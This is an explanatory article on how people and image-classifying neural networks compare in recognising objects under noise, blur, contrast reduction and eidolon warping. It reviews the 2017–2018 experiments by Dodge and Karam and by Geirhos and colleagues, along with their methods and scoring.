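# How people and neural networks generalize across types of image distortion

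## What a distortion test measures

Distortion tests measure how well a person or machine can name the object in a photograph that has been made noisy, blurred, faded or warped. Vision scientists have long given such tests to people. From 2017 onward, researchers also gave them to neural networks, the programs behind most automatic image recognition, and found that the networks' accuracy fell much sooner as distortion increased. Training on one distortion did not always help with another. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, trained a network on photographs with salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels pure black or white, and tested it on uniform noise, which makes every pixel lighter or darker by a random amount. The two look much alike to people, but the network did no better than guessing. An identical network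 trained on uniform noise did better on it than people do.

### From pixels to a category

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers. Each pixel of a greyscale picture usually holds a value from 0 for black to 255 for white (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers who study distortion mostly rescale these values to between 0 and 1.

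An image classifier passes these numbers through many layers to produce one score per category. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the products and applies a simple non-linear rule, such as replacing negative sums with zero. The networks in the early experiments are convolutional, meaning that a layer applies the same small set of weights at every position, so an edge or a patch of fur produces the same response wherever it is in the picture. A last step, called softmax, raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the total of the results, which gives positive numbers that add up to 1. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and bear become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the network classifies the image as a cat.

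Training sets the weights. It starts from random values, runs labelled photographs through the network in small batches, and after each batch shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have raised the network's output for the correct category. The photographs usually come from the version of ImageNet that its makers prepared for a recognition contest, which has about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Some categories are very specific, and more than a hundred are dog breeds. A pretrained network has weights fitted to ordinary photographs like these. The weights normally stay fixed during a test, so the network cannot adapt to a distortion over successive trials.

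Experimenters usually test a trained network on new pictures from the same source as its training pictures. They split a collection at random, train on one part and test on the other, so that both parts follow the same statistical distribution. A network can score high on this in-distribution test by relying on a cue that other pictures lack. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons in pictures where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. They then gave it an out-of-distribution test, which uses pictures from a different distribution than the training set. In these pictures position no longer indicated the shape, and accuracy dropped to random guessing because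 the network had learned where the shapes were and nothing useful about the shapes themselves.

Whether an image is out-of-distribution depends on the training set. A noisy photograph is out-of-distribution for a network trained only on clean photographs, but not for one trained on noisy ones. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) points out that image collections gathered from the web already contain blurred and noisy pictures, so a blur test may present nothing new to a network trained on them. As *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) argues, the term has no clear meaning when applied to people, because what a person sees over a lifetime is not a finite, controlled training set.

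### The distortion types

Some distortions are easiest to define pixel by pixel, and others by their effect on an image's spatial frequencies. Any greyscale picture is a sum of gratings, which are patterns of smooth light and dark stripes, with different widths and angles. A grating's spatial frequency is the number of stripes per unit of distance. Low frequencies, which have broad stripes, carry large shapes and gradual shading, while high frequencies carry edges, texture and fine detail. Each grating also has an amplitude, which is how strong its stripes are, and a phase, which is where they fall. The Fourier transform computes the amplitudes and phases from the pixels, and its inverse turns them back into a picture.

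Most of the recipes below come from Geirhos and colleagues (2018), who used them on greyscale pictures about 256 pixels wide, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

Contrast reduction moves every pixel value toward mid-grey. The new value is *c* × old value + (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the share of contrast that remains. At *c* = 30%, black goes from 0 to 0.35 and white goes from 1 to 0.65.

Uniform noise adds a separate random number to each pixel, with every value between −*w* and *w* equally likely, so *w* sets the strength of the distortion. Geirhos and colleagues cut the contrast to 30% before adding the noise so that no pixel could go past black or white at widths up to *w* = 0.35. At *w* = 0.9, 44.4% of pixels did, and the program clipped them to 0 (black) or 1 (white). Cutting the contrast also affects the results, because even the "no noise" picture in this experiment is grey and faded.

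Gaussian noise also adds a separate random number to each pixel, but draws it from a bell curve, so small changes are common and large ones rare. Its strength is the curve's standard deviation. Salt-and-pepper noise turns each pixel pure black or pure white with probability *p*, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. At *p* = 20%, about four in five pixels keep their exact value, whereas uniform noise changes nearly all of them.

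Low-pass filtering, or blur, replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, which removes high frequencies. Its strength is the standard deviation of the weighting, which ranged from 1 to 40 pixels in the 2018 experiments. High-pass filtering subtracts such a blurred copy from the original and adds back an even grey, leaving thin edges on a grey field. Here a smaller standard deviation makes the distortion stronger, because a narrow blur produces a copy close to the original and subtracting it removes nearly everything. The mildest setting was 3 pixels, and 0.4 pixels left an almost blank picture. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) uses the same two names for a different method, which sets all frequencies outside a chosen block to zero, so filter settings from one paper don't apply to the other.

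Phase noise keeps the amplitude of every grating and shifts its phase by a random angle between −*w* and *w*. At *w* = 180 degrees the phases are completely random, so the gratings no longer line up to form edges and objects.

Koenderink, Valsecchi and colleagues introduced eidolon warping in *Eidolons* (2017). Their algorithm splits an image into layers from coarse to fine, randomly shifts the content of each layer, and recombines them. *Flexibility of emerging face categorization at different levels of abstraction* describes the algorithm step by step. The reach parameter sets how far the content moves, grain sets how fine the distortion is, and coherence sets how much the layers move together. At full coherence, local structure survives even where the overall layout is lost. Geirhos and colleagues held grain constant and tested eight values of reach at three levels of coherence, naming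 the three series eidolon I (fully coherent), II and III (fully incoherent).

Yin and colleagues compared several of these distortions by subtracting the original image from its distorted copy and measuring the frequencies in the difference. Natural photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, while Gaussian noise spreads evenly over all frequencies, so the noise is high-frequency relative to a photograph. Blur also mainly affects high frequencies, while reduced contrast and fog mainly affect low ones. Uniform noise has the same even spread as Gaussian noise because it too treats each pixel independently, and salt-and-pepper noise comes close to it. Spatial frequency alone therefore gives little reason to expect the failure to generalize between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise. The two clearly differ in the size of their changes, since salt-and-pepper noise makes a few extreme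 changes and uniform noise makes a great many moderate ones.

### Reading an accuracy curve

A fair comparison needs a task that both people and networks can do. In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) found that labelling images with the 1,000 ImageNet categories was extremely challenging for an untrained person, and they relied mainly on annotators who had first practised on several hundred images. Geirhos and colleagues instead grouped part of ImageNet into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car, chair and bottle, and called the set 16-class-ImageNet. To get a pretrained network's answer, they add up the softmax values of all the ImageNet categories in each group (every breed of dog for "dog", for example) and choose the group with the largest sum.

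In forced-choice testing, people click on one of 16 icons and are told to guess if unsure. If they could decline to answer, a cautious person who skipped doubtful pictures would score worse than an equally able person who guessed. Requiring an answer also sets a known chance level. With equal numbers of pictures per category, an observer who guesses at random will be right one time in 16 on average, or 6.25%, as will one who clicks "bottle" on every trial.

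The experimenter then repeats the test at several distortion strengths and plots accuracy against strength. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017) describes the typical curve as S-shaped, with accuracy staying high at slight distortion, dropping through a middle range and flattening out at chance. The figures in this table are invented, but they have that shape.

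| Noise width | Observer A | Observer B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 94% |
| 0.05 | 86% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 25% |
| 0.2 | 70% | 8% |
| 0.4 | 30% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 7% | 6% |

A threshold condenses such a curve into one number, the strength at which accuracy passes a fixed level. The 2017 paper uses 50%, which is about midway between chance and a near-perfect score, and draws a straight line between the two nearest measured points. Observer A scores 70% at a width of 0.2 and 30% at 0.4, so A's threshold is halfway between those widths, at 0.3. Observer B passes 50% midway between 0.05 and 0.1, at 0.075. A therefore tolerates noise four times as wide, even though B is more accurate on clean pictures. These estimates are less reliable when the measured points are far apart, because the true curve may bend between them.

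Observer A also degrades gracefully, meaning its accuracy falls by small amounts as the noise grows. At a width of 0.1, A has lost 6 percentage points and B has lost 69. Xu and colleagues use the phrase more broadly, for performance that declines slowly and consistently across distortion types. An observer could degrade gracefully on noise but not meet this broader definition because of one bad result on blur.

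Comparing strengths between distortion types is harder, because a noise width of 0.1 and a blur of 10 pixels have no common unit. Xu and colleagues propose using difficulty for humans as the unit. They convert each accuracy *p* to its logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. They then subtract the average logit for undistorted pictures from the average for distorted ones, and divide by the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. On this scale a high-pass filter of 1 pixel, a blur of 5 pixels and an eidolon I picture with a reach of 8 are about equally hard, though they look very different. If every observer is near-perfect or every observer is guessing, the test cannot distinguish them, so Li and colleagues tuned their distortion strengths to range from almost no difficulty to chance performance.

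### Three questions about robustness

"Robust to distortion" can mean at least three things, and an observer may have one of them without the others.

A distortion test can measure whether a network tolerates stronger distortion than it was trained on, as when a network trained on uniform noise up to a width of 0.1 is tested at 0.3. Training experiments often don't check this. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues drew their training noise from the same set of widths that they later used for testing, so a high score on the trained distortion is an in-distribution result, even when the images are heavily distorted.

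Testing the same noise-trained network on blur instead measures cross-distortion generalization, which is accuracy on a distortion type that was absent from training. Almost every type is new to a network trained only on clean photographs. Nobody can be sure which types are new to people. They have seen rain, snow and fog, and the 2017 paper addresses the objection that this gives them a head start. It replies that people also did much better than networks on eidolons, which hardly anyone can have seen in daily life. That reply is fair but perhaps incomplete, because the same paper notes that eidolons aim to evoke how objects appear at the edge of the visual field, which everyone has experienced.

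Accuracy alone cannot show whether networks make the same errors as people, because a network can match people's accuracy and still fail on pictures that nearly everyone gets right. Two observers who each miss 20 pictures out of 100 may miss the same 20 or have no misses in common. If their errors were unrelated, they would share about 4 misses. Error consistency measures how far their actual agreement differs from the agreement expected by chance.

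## Networks fine-tuned on noise or blur, and human viewers (2017)

In 2017 Samuel Dodge and Lina Karam of Arizona State University published three papers on networks trained on noise or blur, two of which compared such networks with people. Their results are now out of date, because they tested networks designed in 2014 and 2015 and trained them on few distorted pictures, and newer networks do far better. In 2025 Li and colleagues found that the best networks matched or beat the best human observers on six new distortions. For contrast, they cited Dodge and Karam's 2019 paper, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions*, as an example from when people were still far ahead.

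### Fine-tuning before 2017

Dodge and Karam began by testing four pretrained networks in *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), using 10,000 ImageNet pictures with blur, Gaussian noise, reduced contrast or one of two kinds of file compression. Compression had little effect on accuracy until picture quality was very low, and the networks were fairly robust to reduced contrast. Blur and noise lowered accuracy much more. At a noise standard deviation of 90, on a scale from 0 to 255, average accuracy was below 20%, although Dodge and Karam judged that people could still recognise the pictures easily. They called training on low-quality pictures an obvious solution, but left it for future work and warned that it might lower accuracy on good pictures.

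Two other groups soon tried it by fine-tuning, which means training a pretrained network further on new pictures. In *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks*, Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich (2016) used VGG16, a network of 13 convolutional layers and 3 final layers without the shared weights. They counted an answer as correct if the right category was among the network's five highest scores. Strong defocus blur, which spreads each point of the picture into a disc with a radius of 8 pixels, cut accuracy from 90.9% to 61.0%. They then fine-tuned the network on a mixture of sharp pictures and four strengths of defocus blur. After three passes through the training set, it scored 87.0% on the strong blur and 90.6% on sharp pictures, almost as high as before. Its accuracy on sharp pictures depended on including them in the mixture. A network fine-tuned on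 the strong blur alone scored 88.4% on that blur but only 16.1% on sharp pictures.

Training on one kind of blur did not always help with other kinds. Training on camera shake, which smears the picture along an irregular path, raised accuracy on strong defocus blur from 61.0% to 82.4% and also helped with horizontal motion blur. But training on the four strengths of defocus blur lowered accuracy on horizontal motion blur from 83.3% to 80.7%. Vasiljevic and colleagues thought this was probably because defocus removes fine detail in every direction, while horizontal motion removes it in only one.

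Zhou, Song and Cheung (2017), in *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, fine-tuned only the first three layers of AlexNet, an older network, on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. This lowered the error rate on distorted pictures from 53.1% to 47.7% and left the rate on clean ones at 42.9%. Every distorted picture in this experiment, in both training and testing, combined motion blur, defocus blur and noise, so the experiment did not test transfer between types of distortion. The noise was also faint, with a standard deviation of at most 4 out of 255.

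### One network for noise and another for blur

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks*, measured transfer between types of distortion. They chose Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur because noise adds high frequencies and blur removes them. They used four collections of photographs. Caltech101 and Caltech256 show common objects in roughly 101 and 256 categories, and the others were a set of indoor scenes and a 50-category part of ImageNet.

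The researchers first fine-tuned VGG16 on clean pictures from each collection, using 25 per category for the Caltech sets. Starting from that network, they trained one network on noise, another on blur, and a joint network on both. For the single-distortion networks, they distorted half the pictures in every batch and left the rest clean. For the joint network, they made a quarter noisy and a quarter blurred. They drew the distortion strengths at random from the range they later tested, which went up to a standard deviation of 100 for noise and 10 for blur.

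The researchers summarised each accuracy curve by the area under it, scaled so that a network with perfect accuracy at every distortion strength would score 1.00. This is roughly the average accuracy over the whole range of strengths. The last row of the table is for a combined system described below.

| Fine-tuned on | Caltech101, noise | Caltech101, blur | Caltech256, noise | Caltech256, blur |
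|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures only | 0.58 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Noise | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.54 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Noise and blur | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

On Caltech101, training on noise raised the noise score by 0.21 and the blur score by 0.05. Training on blur doubled the blur score and left the noise score unchanged. Across all four collections, each specialised network gained between 0.20 and 0.39 on the distortion it was trained on and changed by between −0.03 and +0.05 on the other. Fine-tuning on one distortion therefore did little to help or harm performance on the other. The clean images that made up half of each batch may have limited the harm, given what happened to the network that Vasiljevic and colleagues trained on strong blur alone.

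Transfer between noise and blur is hard because the two are opposites. A reader of these results alone could reasonably have expected better transfer between two kinds of noise, which makes the later failure to transfer between salt-and-pepper and uniform noise more surprising.

Dodge and Karam also argued that a network can adapt to one distortion type but not to several at once. Their results support only a weaker claim, since the joint network evidently handled both noise and blur quite well after training on both. It fell short of the specialised networks by at most 0.05 on any collection, and was slightly ahead on Caltech101 noise. Some of the shortfall may come from less training on each distortion, because each batch had half as many noisy pictures as the noise network's and half as many blurred ones as the blur network's.

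To look for changes inside the networks, Dodge and Karam searched for pictures that would excite single units in a late convolutional layer. They started from random pixels and adjusted them step by step to increase a unit's response. Some units responded to the same patterns before and after fine-tuning. For others, they found no such picture in a specialised network, which they took as a sign that fine-tuning may turn some units off. This is weak evidence, since a search from a random start can fail even if a suitable picture exists.

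### A mixture of experts

To fix this, they kept the specialised networks and combined their outputs using a mixture of experts. A mixture of experts consists of several networks, each trained on a different part of a problem, and a gating network that computes each one's weight for a given input. Here the experts were the clean, noise and blur versions of VGG16. All three process the same picture, and the system computes a weighted sum of their softmax outputs. Suppose a noisy picture of a cat gets a value for "cat" of 0.3 from the clean expert, 0.8 from the noise expert and 0.2 from the blur expert. With weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.69, compared with 0.43 for a plain average.

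The gating network's only input is the picture. To train it, Dodge and Karam first grouped the validation pictures by distortion type and strength, and calculated the weights that gave the best combined predictions for each group. They then trained the gating network to output those weights when given a picture. It has about 98,500 parameters, compared with 135 million in each expert. The best weights were nearly equal for mildly distorted pictures, because averaging several networks tends to cancel some of their errors, but for strongly distorted pictures most of the weight went to the expert for that distortion type.

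The mixture had the highest average score on all four collections. It beat the joint network by 0.02 to 0.05, a modest gain given that it had three times as many parameters. Most of that gain came from picking the right expert, since a version that used only the expert with the largest weight scored within 0.02 of the full mixture.

Dodge and Karam then tried to shrink the system by letting the experts share layers. Sharing the early layers removed few parameters, because most of VGG16's parameters are in its last layers, and sharing more than the early layers hurt accuracy badly. It worked much better to share the last three layers, frozen as trained on clean pictures, and let each expert adapt only the layers before them. This cut the total from 405 million parameters to 164 million, and the average score on Caltech101 went from 0.76 to 0.77. They inferred that the early layers most need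 to adapt to a distortion. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' finding, on a set of small colour pictures, that fine-tuning the first three layers worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole network.

A mixture of this kind solves the generalization problem only for distortions that its designers know in advance. If someone gives it a picture with salt-and-pepper noise or an eidolon warp, the gating network still has to divide the weight among clean, noise and blur experts, none of which trained on such pictures. Dodge and Karam didn't test a third distortion. They wrote that the method could easily extend to many more types, but each extension means choosing a type, training an expert for it and retraining the gating network. *Distortion Robust Image Classification using Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) criticised a version of the method called MixQualNet as a set of identical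 networks, one per distortion type, that is slow to train. Sharing layers partly addresses this criticism but doesn't help with distortions that nobody anticipated.

In a later mixture, too, every kind of damage in the test had its own expert. *Mixture of Robust Experts (MoRE)* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combined experts for fog, snow and adversarial perturbations, which are small changes calculated to make a network fail, and tested them on tiny pictures in ten categories. The fog expert scored 88.4% on fog. On snow it scored 48.6%, compared with 32.1% for a network trained on clean pictures and 82.7% for the snow expert, so fog training helped somewhat with snow, but much less than snow training did. The mixture scored 65.2% on fog and 62.0% on snow, well below the matching expert in both cases.

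### Ten dog breeds and unlimited time

A network may do badly on distorted pictures because strong blur or noise has destroyed the information that anyone would need to recognise them. Dodge and Karam tested people to find out how much recognisable content was left. For *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017), they recruited 15 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. The participants sorted photographs into ten dog breeds, including the border collie, the basenji and the miniature poodle. Dodge and Karam chose breeds because they wanted categories that were hard to tell apart.

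The participants first looked through 25 clean example pictures of each breed, then classified 50 clean pictures with an average accuracy of 92.9%. Dodge and Karam excluded one person whose score of 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing, suggested they weren't trying. The main test had 100 pictures with blur and 100 with noise, each at five strengths. The noise went up to a standard deviation of 200, twice the earlier maximum, because people in a preliminary trial still did well at 100. At 200, noise pushes about half of mid-grey pixels past pure black or white.

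Participants could look at each picture for as long as they liked, and the median time on the clean pictures was six seconds. When they pointed at a breed's name, the screen showed example pictures of that breed, so they didn't need to remember what each breed looked like.

Dodge and Karam took three pretrained networks (VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50) and replaced the last layer of each with one that classifies the ten breeds. They trained the new layer on the 250 clean images, then fine-tuned separate copies of the networks on noisy or blurred versions of those images. People and networks were about equally accurate on clean images. On distorted images, the fine-tuned networks were more accurate than those without this fine-tuning, but much less accurate than people.

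People lost accuracy faster with blur than with noise, and the networks did the opposite. This difference between the groups is more informative than either result alone. A different choice of strengths could have made either distortion look harder, but it would have affected both groups, since they classified the same pictures at the same strengths. Dodge and Karam suggested that the networks rely on texture, which noise disrupts, while people can fall back on the overall shape of the scene.

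They conceded that they had used few pictures and breeds, but did not expect a larger experiment to change their conclusions significantly. The following year, Geirhos and colleagues contradicted one of those conclusions when they trained networks from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet and found that specialised networks beat people on the distortion they had been trained on. The two experiments differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, including the categories and the viewing time, but 25 training pictures per breed is very few for learning to recognise dogs through heavy noise. The gap that remained after fine-tuning may therefore be due more to the training set than to a limit on what such networks can learn.

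### A tenth of a second in the laboratory

People with unlimited viewing time can move their eyes and study one part of a picture after another, whereas these networks process the picture in a single pass. Experimenters using Mechanical Turk also cannot control screen brightness or viewing distance. Dodge and Karam (2017), in *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, therefore brought eight participants into a laboratory and showed them each picture for 100 milliseconds, which is too short for an eye movement. A cross appeared in the middle of the screen for half a second before and after each picture, and then the participant had to choose a category.

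Dodge and Karam used eight easy categories from Caltech101, including butterfly, elephant and flamingo, because dog breeds would have been too difficult at that speed. Participants scored 99.3% on clean pictures. The test had 80 pictures for blur and 80 for noise, again at five strengths. The networks were VGG16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. Each had one version fine-tuned on clean pictures and others fine-tuned on a mixture of clean and distorted pictures.

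People did much better than the networks trained on clean pictures. The networks fine-tuned on distortion did almost as well as people except at the strongest distortions. ResNet-50 did best on noise, and VGG16 came closest to people on blur.

The gap was much narrower than in the dog-breed study, but it's unclear why. Dodge and Karam had both shortened the viewing time and made the categories easier, and either change could have narrowed the gap. They noted that colour alone might be enough to recognise such simple categories, and that harder ones might reveal a larger gap.

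They also concluded that even the early stages of human vision, without eye movements or higher-level processes, outperform the networks. The display time alone can't establish that, because the brain may go on processing a picture after it has left the screen, and a plain cross does little to interrupt this. Geirhos and colleagues followed each picture with 200 milliseconds of patterned noise to minimize this later processing. The laboratory study had no such mask, so its participants could process each picture for longer than the 100 milliseconds it was shown.

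Fine-tuning also gave the networks something like the experience people may already have with noisy and blurred pictures. In 2017, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues had compared people with networks trained only on ordinary photographs, which Dodge and Karam thought was unfair.

### How the human tests counted correct answers

Both human studies shortened the test by showing each picture first at its strongest distortion. If the participant named it correctly, Dodge and Karam counted it as correct at all the weaker strengths too, without showing it again. If not, they showed it again later with less distortion, and so on down to the clean version. This order also prevented participants from recognising a badly distorted picture only because they had already seen a clearer copy. Dodge and Karam tested the networks with the same procedure.

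The assumption behind this scoring method is plausible when an observer really recognises the picture, but the method also counts a lucky guess as correct at every weaker distortion, and a wrong guess is followed by another try. With ten breeds, an observer who guesses at random each time will be right on 10% of pictures at the strongest distortion. At the next strength the score is 1 − 0.9² = 19%, because the observer has had two chances. By the weakest of the five distortions it reaches 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. With eight categories, the score rises from 12.5% to 49%.

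The same rule can affect people and networks differently. Someone who varies their guesses benefits from every new try, and may also realise that a picture has returned because the last answer was wrong, while an observer who always gives the same answer gains nothing from a repeat. In the dog-breed study, the networks trained on clean pictures assigned most of the heavily distorted pictures to one or two breeds, so the rule probably favoured people over those networks at the weaker distortions. The fine-tuned networks did this less. Scores at the strongest distortion avoid this problem because they depend on a single try, and it was at this strength that people still outperformed the fine-tuned networks in the laboratory.

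The small number of pictures also adds uncertainty. With 100 pictures and a true accuracy of 50%, a measured score will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, and sometimes by 10. Differences between people and networks are somewhat more reliable, because both classified the same pictures. Sampling error could explain a narrow gap in the laboratory study, but probably not the large gap on dog breeds.

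None of the three papers compared people with specialised networks on a distortion the networks had not been trained on. *Quality Resilient Deep Neural Networks* tested the noise network on blur and the blur network on noise, but had no human participants. In the other two papers, Dodge and Karam compared people with networks fine-tuned on the same distortion used in the test. A comparison of cross-distortion generalization would need scores for the blur network and for people on the same noisy pictures. With only two distortion types, the only other such comparison would be between the noise network and people on blurry pictures.

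## Twelve distortions shown to people and to ImageNet networks (2017–2018)

Tests with only noise and blur cannot show whether people are more robust than networks in general. While Dodge and Karam were running their studies, a group at the University of Tübingen tested people and pretrained networks on a wider range of distortions. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues reported results for greyscale pictures, reduced contrast, uniform noise and eidolons. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues expanded the set to twelve experiments, counting the three eidolon series separately. People did better than the networks in ten of the twelve, by a little in three and by much more in seven. The networks date from 2012 to 2015, and later ones trained on far more pictures have closed much of the gap.

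Wichmann, Janssen and colleagues (2017) explain in *Methods and measurements to compare men against machines* why the group used distortions. Two observers who name nearly every clean photograph correctly may do so in different ways. If their accuracy also falls in the same way as distortion increases, that is much stronger evidence that they rely on similar features.

### From 1,000 categories to 16

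The researchers wanted the categories in 16-class-ImageNet to have names that people would naturally use, so they started from the 91 categories of MS COCO, another collection of labelled photographs. They then used WordNet, a database that records which things are kinds of other things, to find the ImageNet categories that belong to each one, such as all the kinds of dog. They kept the 16 categories that were unambiguous and had enough pictures: airplane, bicycle, boat, car, truck, chair, bottle, clock, keyboard, knife, oven, bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant.

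They then removed pictures that were too small or already greyscale, and the 5% whose average brightness was furthest from the rest. Eyes adapt to a screen's brightness, so a very dark photograph in the middle of a session is hard to recognise regardless of the distortion. This left 213,555 pictures.

A pretrained network produces 1,000 softmax values, which the researchers had to convert into one of 16 answers. In both studies they ignored every ImageNet category outside the 16 groups. In 2017 they chose the group containing the highest remaining value, and in 2018 they added up the values in each group and chose the group with the largest sum. The two rules can give different answers if, for example, a network gives a value of 0.2 to one kind of bottle and 0.002 to each of 110 dog breeds. The 2017 rule then gives "bottle", but the 2018 rule gives "dog", because the breeds add up to 0.22.

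Adding up the values favours groups with many members. Geirhos and colleagues later called this method suboptimal and derived a better rule. The choice of rule can matter for a distorted picture, where the values are more even, but it matters little for a clear one, where one value is far above the others. The networks were far behind people on noise and eidolons under both rules, so the rule is unlikely to be the main cause of those gaps.

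### A trial of 2.2 seconds

Each trial began with a small square shown in the middle of the screen for 300 milliseconds so that participants knew where to look. The picture then appeared for 200 milliseconds, long enough for people to recognise an object in an ordinary photograph without moving their eyes.

The short display was meant to make the human task more like that of the networks, which process a picture in a single pass. The brain also has many connections that run back from later visual areas to earlier ones, which could help a person recognise an unclear picture. To limit this feedback, the researchers showed a mask for 200 milliseconds as soon as the picture disappeared. The mask gives the early visual areas something new to process before the later ones can send much back. It was made of pink noise, a cloudy pattern that, like photographs, is strongest at low spatial frequencies.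 Geirhos and colleagues say only that a mask minimises feedback as far as an experiment of this kind can.

Participants then had 1,500 milliseconds to click on one of 16 icons. If they clicked more than once, the last click counted. Trials without a click counted as errors and made up 1.2% of trials in the 2017 study. Because the pace was fixed, participants couldn't gain accuracy by taking longer over difficult pictures.

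Participants sat in a dark room with their chins on a rest, 123 centimetres from a calibrated monitor, where the picture covered 3 degrees of the visual field in each direction. Viewing conditions matter more for distorted pictures than for ordinary ones. Moving back from the screen can make fine detail in a high-pass filtered picture harder to see, and the wrong brightness settings can completely hide a picture with 1% contrast.

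Each experiment had only three to six participants, but each of them saw more than a thousand pictures. In the noise experiment, five people each saw 1,280 pictures, ten for every combination of 16 categories and eight noise widths. The session took 47 minutes, not counting breaks and practice. With 160 answers per width, each person's accuracy has a standard error of at most 4 percentage points, so the researchers could draw a usable curve for every participant. Pooling all five people gives 800 answers per width and a standard error of less than 2 points. That error covers only chance variation in which pictures they saw, and a sample of five students in their twenties can't show how much people in general differ.

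No participant saw the same picture twice. Unlike in Dodge and Karam's studies, each answer therefore counted only at the distortion strength shown, and the strengths came in random order.

### Noise and eidolons in 2017

The first study compared people with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG16 in 39,680 trials. Noise produced the most dramatic result. All pictures in the noise experiment, including the "no noise" ones in this table, are greyscale with 30% contrast.

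| Observer | No noise | Noise width 0.1 | Loss in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% | 5.4 |
| VGG16 | 89.9% | 44.0% | 45.9 |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% | 47.7 |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% | 50.7 |

VGG16's accuracy was 9 points higher than people's on images without noise and 31 points lower at a noise width of 0.1. Sampling error cannot explain a change of that size. At a width of 0.35, all three networks were at chance level, while people still got 45.6% right.

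Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise widths at which the networks were about as accurate as people, running extra tests when none of the original widths gave a match. People scored 45.6% at a width of 0.35. To match that score, the noise had to be reduced to 0.10 for VGG16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet, so people tolerated noise between 3.5 and almost 6 times as wide as the networks did. The ratios were similar at about 17% accuracy, where the width was 0.60 for people and between 0.10 and 0.19 for the networks.

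The ratio of widths is more useful than the loss in accuracy at one chosen width because it shows that the networks' whole curves are shifted toward much weaker noise. The loss depends partly on the observer's starting accuracy, and a width of 0.1 falls where people's curve is still flat and the networks' curves are steep.

People and networks were about equally accurate on eidolons at the lowest reach, where the picture hardly changes, and at the highest, where both performed at chance. Their accuracy differed in between, and in the fully coherent series the gap was largest at a reach of 8, where people averaged 75.3% and the three networks averaged 38.3%. Accuracy was generally lower on less coherent eidolons, but the overall pattern was the same. The three networks performed similarly on eidolons, though they differed a good deal on contrast and noise.

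### Colour and contrast in 2017

Removing colour made much less difference. People lost 1.9 percentage points, GoogLeNet 2.9, VGG16 3.8 and AlexNet 7.7. The loss was statistically significant for each network but not for any of the three participants, even though one participant lost 3.9 points, more than GoogLeNet or VGG16. That participant had 640 trials in each condition and each network had 4,480, so the test could detect a smaller loss in the networks. AlexNet seems to have relied on colour more than people did, but the evidence for the other two networks is much less clear.

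At low contrast, the results depended on the network and even on the file format. At full contrast, people, GoogLeNet and VGG16 all scored between about 91% and 94%, and AlexNet scored 84%. As contrast fell, AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people, but VGG16 did not. At 1% contrast, VGG16 still got 17.5% right, while people and the other networks performed at chance.

The researchers first saved these pictures as JPEG files, as ImageNet does, and then repeated the test with PNG files. JPEG compression saves space by discarding faint variation, which is nearly all that a very low-contrast picture contains. At 1% contrast, every pixel value lies between 0.495 and 0.505, so in a file with 256 shades of grey, the whole photograph has about four shades. Switching to PNG raised average accuracy by 8.8 points for VGG16, 3.3 for GoogLeNet, 2.7 for people and 1.6 for AlexNet. VGG16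 beat people at the two lowest contrasts once the JPEG compression was removed. The format barely affected the networks' scores on colour, noise or eidolons.

The three people who took the PNG test had all taken the JPEG test about six months earlier, so some of the human gain may be due to practice rather than format. If so, compression hurt VGG16 even more, relative to people, than these averages show.

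### Six more distortions and newer networks

For the 2018 study, Geirhos and colleagues added false colour, low-pass and high-pass filtering, phase noise, power equalisation and rotation. They kept GoogLeNet and replaced the other two networks with ResNet-152, which has 152 layers, and VGG19, a deeper version of VGG16.

The 82,880 human trials in this study include the 39,680 from 2017. The 2018 results for noise, contrast, greyscale and eidolons therefore reuse the 2017 human answers to test newer networks. The remaining 43,200 trials come from the six new experiments, each with six participants. Geirhos's *Generalisation humans DNNs* describes the public version of the data, which lists every answer with the picture's category, the distortion strength and the response time. Anyone can therefore compare a new network with the same people without testing them again.

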